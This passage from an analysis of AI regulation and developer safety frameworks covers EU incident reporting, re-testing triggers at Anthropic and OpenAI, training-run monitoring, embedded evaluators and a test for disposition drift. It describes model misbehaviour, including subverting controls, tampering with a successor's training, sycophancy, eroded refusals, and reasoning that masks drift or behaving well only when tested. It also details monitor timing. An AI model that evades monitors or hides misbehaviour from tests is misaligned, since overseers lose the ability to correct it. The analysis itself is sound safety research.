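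Suppose the update moves 2,000 patients a year from high to low risk, and 100 of them later deteriorate on the ward. If C detects 95 per cent of such cases on its sensitive setting and 80 per cent on its normal one, it will miss 20 of these patients instead of 5. Patients who move from low to high risk will get a more sensitive alarm, so total missed cases could rise or fall. Testing A alone would show only that it had become more accurate.

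The hospital could measure the effect by running the old version of A in the background, as a frozen copy of one part of the chain. Staff could use stored records of patients' vital signs to work out which alarms C would have raised under the old ratings, then compare them with the alarms it did raise.

It is less clear who should do this. CERRE finds it hard to say where in such a chain the substantial modification occurs, or which company is responsible. Article 72 requires providers to analyse how their system interacts with other AI systems where relevant, but A's vendor may not have access to C's alarms.

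Incident reports may not reveal the cause either. For AI medical devices, *Article 73* limits reports under the Act to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Deaths and injuries go through the reporting system for medical devices instead. If C missed an emergency, a report would probably name C but might not mention the update to A.

### What the Act requires providers to count

A serious incident, as Osborne Clarke's text of the Act defines it, is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

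- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Providers must report these incidents to national authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on type and severity, according to Jones Walker (2025). The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists the aims as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, enabling quick action and building public trust. Individual reports suit these aims. If a faulty system kills someone, the authorities should find out within days rather than in an annual total.

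However, the number of reports would not show how much harm a system does, because it leaves out exposure. Also, a provider that looks harder for incidents will find more of them and appear less safe.

Some harms are visible only across many cases. An older applicant can't tell from one rejection that the recruitment tool makes more mistakes with older people. If the retailer or vendor discovers the pattern, it may count as a breach of anti-discrimination law and therefore as a serious incident. But the pattern could lead to a single report whether it affected 40 people or 240.

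Article 72 comes closer to requiring providers to measure total harm. They must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life and use it to check that the system still complies. But neither article requires them to estimate total harm, report exposure or compare the system with an earlier version. A provider could therefore monitor the recruitment tool's overall error rate for four years and find nothing wrong.

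The monitoring plan could fill this gap. The Commission must publish guidance on these plans, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The template could have providers record how many decisions each version of a system made, estimate how many were harmful to each group of people, and compare the results with those of the original version.

For the recruitment tool, recruiters could judge a random 5 per cent of all applications without seeing the tool's ranking. The sample would include about 100 well-qualified older applicants and 100 well-qualified younger ones each year. In year 4, the tool would wrongly reject about 16 of the older group and 4 of the younger group. Multiplying by 20 gives estimates of 320 and 80 wrongful rejections among all applicants. The original version, run on the same sample, would wrongly reject about 10 from each group, which scales up to 200. Retraining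 would therefore have led to roughly 120 extra wrongful rejections of older people that year.

A sample of this size would detect the gap between the groups about 80 per cent of the time in year 4, but only about 15 per cent of the time in year 2. The retailer would need a larger sample to detect the drift early.

Checking for bias by ethnicity or disability requires sensitive personal data. The EU's Omnibus lets companies that use high-risk systems process this data to detect and correct bias, if they have no adequate alternative and follow strict safeguards. But it doesn't require them to look for bias, so the retailer could lawfully choose not to check.

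## Re-testing frontier models that change between releases

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones, called frontier models, largely decide for themselves when to test them again. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company follows the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

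### What makes a developer test again

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the company's models in public use and some that only its staff use. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must do the same within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those models.

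OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to new or updated models that might reach a dangerous level of ability that existing safeguards don't address. For the EU, OpenAI promises to update its report on a model if something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risks. It checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can leave a report unchanged if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice.

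| Possible trigger | Anthropic | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing power | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Time | Report every 3–6 months | Not listed | Check every 6 months |
| Greater ability | If significant | If it could reach a new threshold | If material |
| New tools or features | Not listed | If existing reports no longer apply | If they materially increase risk |
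| Signs of failure | Not listed | Review if safeguards seem not to work | After a serious incident |
| Growing memory | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Under an earlier policy, from October 2024, Anthropic aimed to do a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements from post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Effective compute combines computing power and training efficiency, so doubling both would have been enough. Anthropic could calculate effective compute, but it has to judge for itself whether its model is "significantly more capable".

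Before October 2024, the interval was three months. Anthropic (2026) explains in its record of changes that it finished one round of tests three days late, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. This is a sensible reason to do thorough tests less often, but a developer could still run a short test that needs few resources on every update. OpenAI's EU framework describes "light touch" evaluations of this kind, but OpenAI says only that it may run them "from time to time".

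A Risk Report can describe Anthropic's models as they stood 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. A change made just after one cut-off date could therefore take about seven months to appear in a report, unless it made the model significantly more capable. A version that enters and leaves service between two cut-off dates may not appear at all.

Outsiders also have to trust the company's account. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the added transparency of the Risk Reports but notes that they rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic must get an outside review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one, or if a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and also leaves out important information.

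### Changes that trigger nothing

Most of the triggers concern what a model can do, so a change in what it tends to do can fail to set them off. The GPT-4o update, for example, made ChatGPT sycophantic but not noticeably better at building weapons. The Preparedness Framework also counts harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The EU framework has a lower threshold, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Harm from dangerous advice that a chatbot gave to 10,000 people in separate conversations might not meet either definition. OpenAI tests for some of these harms under other policies, but those also have gaps, as described in the section on GPT-4o.

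The frameworks also don't require a new test as a system's memory fills up. OpenAI might assess a memory feature when it first adds it, but what the memory accumulates later can change how the system behaves. The coding agent SE-Agent, for example, refused far fewer malicious requests after building up a memory, although its weights stayed the same.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples, raises a similar problem. The Preparedness Framework covers the decision to let customers fine-tune a model, but not each model they then make. When OpenAI itself fine-tunes a model that is below the "High" danger threshold, the framework ordinarily requires no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that the new model is significantly more capable.

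The framework also covers small updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A developer can't identify these updates without testing them, so the rule works only if the developer already tests small updates.

Anthropic's rule handles gradual gains in ability better. The company compares a new model with those whose risks it has already analysed, so unanalysed updates don't move the baseline. Updates that are each too small to trigger an analysis could eventually do so together. The rule doesn't protect against a gradual loss of good behaviour in this way.

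### What a pre-release test can and can't prevent

Testing a model before release can prevent its faults from ever harming the public. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

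However, such a test comes too late to catch harm during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. It also says that a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face began much earlier in development than a test of the final checkpoint would.

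OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI had not previously monitored every training run in which models used tools, but it now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as its Sol models.

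OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real violation within another 30 minutes, so a model could keep acting for about an hour after detection. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

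Monitoring a frontier model during training comes closer to measuring harm during adaptation than any release test does. If OpenAI published the numbers of confirmed violations and monitored steps, outsiders could calculate something like Safety Gym's cost rate for the model's training.

A release test also can't show how a model will behave after later updates, with more in its memory or under different settings. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* recognises part of this problem by setting out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. That is a drawback, but the shelved model shows what the requirements can prevent.

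### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

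Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will look at training, evaluations and internal use to study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether training encourages this. Apollo Research has the right to explain publicly what limits applied to its work, which will help readers tell whether the team found no problem or had no access to the relevant evidence.

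Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests to learn how well the tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI started the programme voluntarily.

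Apollo Research's pilot covers changes during training, which improves on testing only the final checkpoint. But the stated aims of the Apollo Research and Transluce pilots don't include tracking updates to models already in public use or counting harm to users. Transluce's review may improve tests that OpenAI later applies to updates, and METR may be able to use its broader access at Anthropic to examine updates as well as launches.

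To measure harm during adaptation, evaluators would need a list of every version in use, the number of conversations each version handled, and a random sample of those conversations. Six weeks would be too short to learn about harms that users report months later.

### Detecting drift from a model's answers

People outside a company usually can't inspect a model's weights, but they can ask it the same questions before and after a change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) offers a careful way to do this. A model's disposition is its stable tendency to behave in certain ways, such as refusing dangerous requests, and drift is a change in that tendency. Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed measures for EU law that focus on ability, whereas Kaplan's can detect when a model behaves worse even though its ability hasn't increased.

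The instrument has three sets of questions:

- **Self-interest:** 30 questions test whether the model turns down resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't require.
- **Oversight:** 30 questions test whether it accepts that its operator may stop or modify it.
- **Harmful requests:** 35 questions from HarmBench, an existing benchmark, test whether it refuses.

Each question in the first two sets comes in six wordings. Another AI model sorts the replies into categories, and hedged or conditional answers count as not aligned. The aligned rate is the share of replies that show the desired behaviour, and:

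drift = aligned rate of the changed model − aligned rate of the reference model

Kaplan first measured how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Forty model set-ups answered every question twice. On self-interest, the aligned rate typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. Most of this noise came from the models' randomness rather than the AI judge, which gave the same label 98.5 per cent of the time when it scored 600 replies again.

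The smallest drift that the instrument has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is:

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

This minimum was about 3 points for self-interest when Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering. It was between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, because their answers varied more. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing a minimum of 10.8 points to 5 would take 30 × (10.8 ÷ 5)², or about 140 questions.

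The instrument is much less sensitive to changes in how often a model refuses harmful requests, where the smallest change it can detect is between 11 and 23 percentage points. Qwen refused 87 per cent of these requests before any fine-tuning and 79 per cent after fine-tuning on correct medical advice. Kaplan can't tell whether this 8-point fall was real.

### When reasoning hides the drift

Kaplan then caused drift deliberately, by fine-tuning both models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share with subtly harmful answers. The reference was the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers, so the comparison isolates the effect of the harmful ones. The first three rows below show drift in self-interest, in percentage points. The last two show how often Qwen gave harmful answers to medical questions that it hadn't trained on:

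| Harmful share of training examples | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drift, Qwen with reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Drift, Qwen without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Drift, Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen without reasoning | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

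The model trained on 75 per cent harmful answers looked almost the same as the one trained on none when reasoning was on, but its aligned rate was 30 points lower when reasoning was off. A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the drift. Readings of the model's internal activity also shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, so the training had changed the model even when its answers looked normal.

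This matters because operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. A model could pass its tests with reasoning on and behave much worse after an operator changes one setting. None of the frameworks lists a change in reasoning as a trigger for re-testing, although OpenAI could treat it as a significant change in how people use the model. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

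### What outsiders could learn from repeated tests

Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that shows why outside testing is useful. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, even though the model name was the same.

An outsider could run Kaplan's questions when a model is released and again every week. Testing weekly at a 5 per cent error rate would produce two or three false alarms a year on a model that never changed, so the outsider would need a sequential test like those in the section on staged rollouts. Small shifts would still be hard to interpret. Kaplan found that results for the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, and customers of a commercial service can't choose the server.

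The results for each set of questions need to stay separate. In an early trial with seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan's overall score didn't change even though some of the individual scores did. If one of seven scores falls by 14 points and the others stay the same, the average falls by only 2.

The instrument is also poor at detecting rare harms. If a model's failure rate on some kind of question rose from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the instrument would probably miss the change, because this hundredfold increase is less than one percentage point. Even a clear result would not measure total harm, which also depends on how often real users ask such questions.

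Kaplan tested only two small models, and their drift came from deliberate fine-tuning rather than a provider's ordinary updates. The questions also look like test questions. Kaplan found no sign that this affected the results, but a model that behaves well only in tests could score well on them and still cause harm elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whom Kaplan cites, found that further safety training made a model look aligned in chat tests while it continued to misbehave as an agent. An outside tester should therefore include agent tasks, and keep some questions secret so that the developer can't train the model on them.

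### NIST's argument for continuous monitoring

On 9 June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems to keep them secure. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

Gödel's first theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statements about whole numbers unprovable. Adding one of those statements as an axiom still leaves others unprovable. If an AI system's safeguards are incomplete in a similar way, fixing one gap will always leave another, so a developer can't close every gap before release.

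This kind of argument is a good reason to keep looking for faults. It can establish that a gap exists, but not how often the gap leads to harm while the system adapts. Of two systems with gaps, one may fail once a year and the other a thousand times a day. Only a count of failures and exposure can distinguish them.

Continuous updating can also cause harm, since an update that fixes one fault may introduce another. A developer that follows NIST's advice would need to test every update for changes in behaviour, which neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's framework requires.
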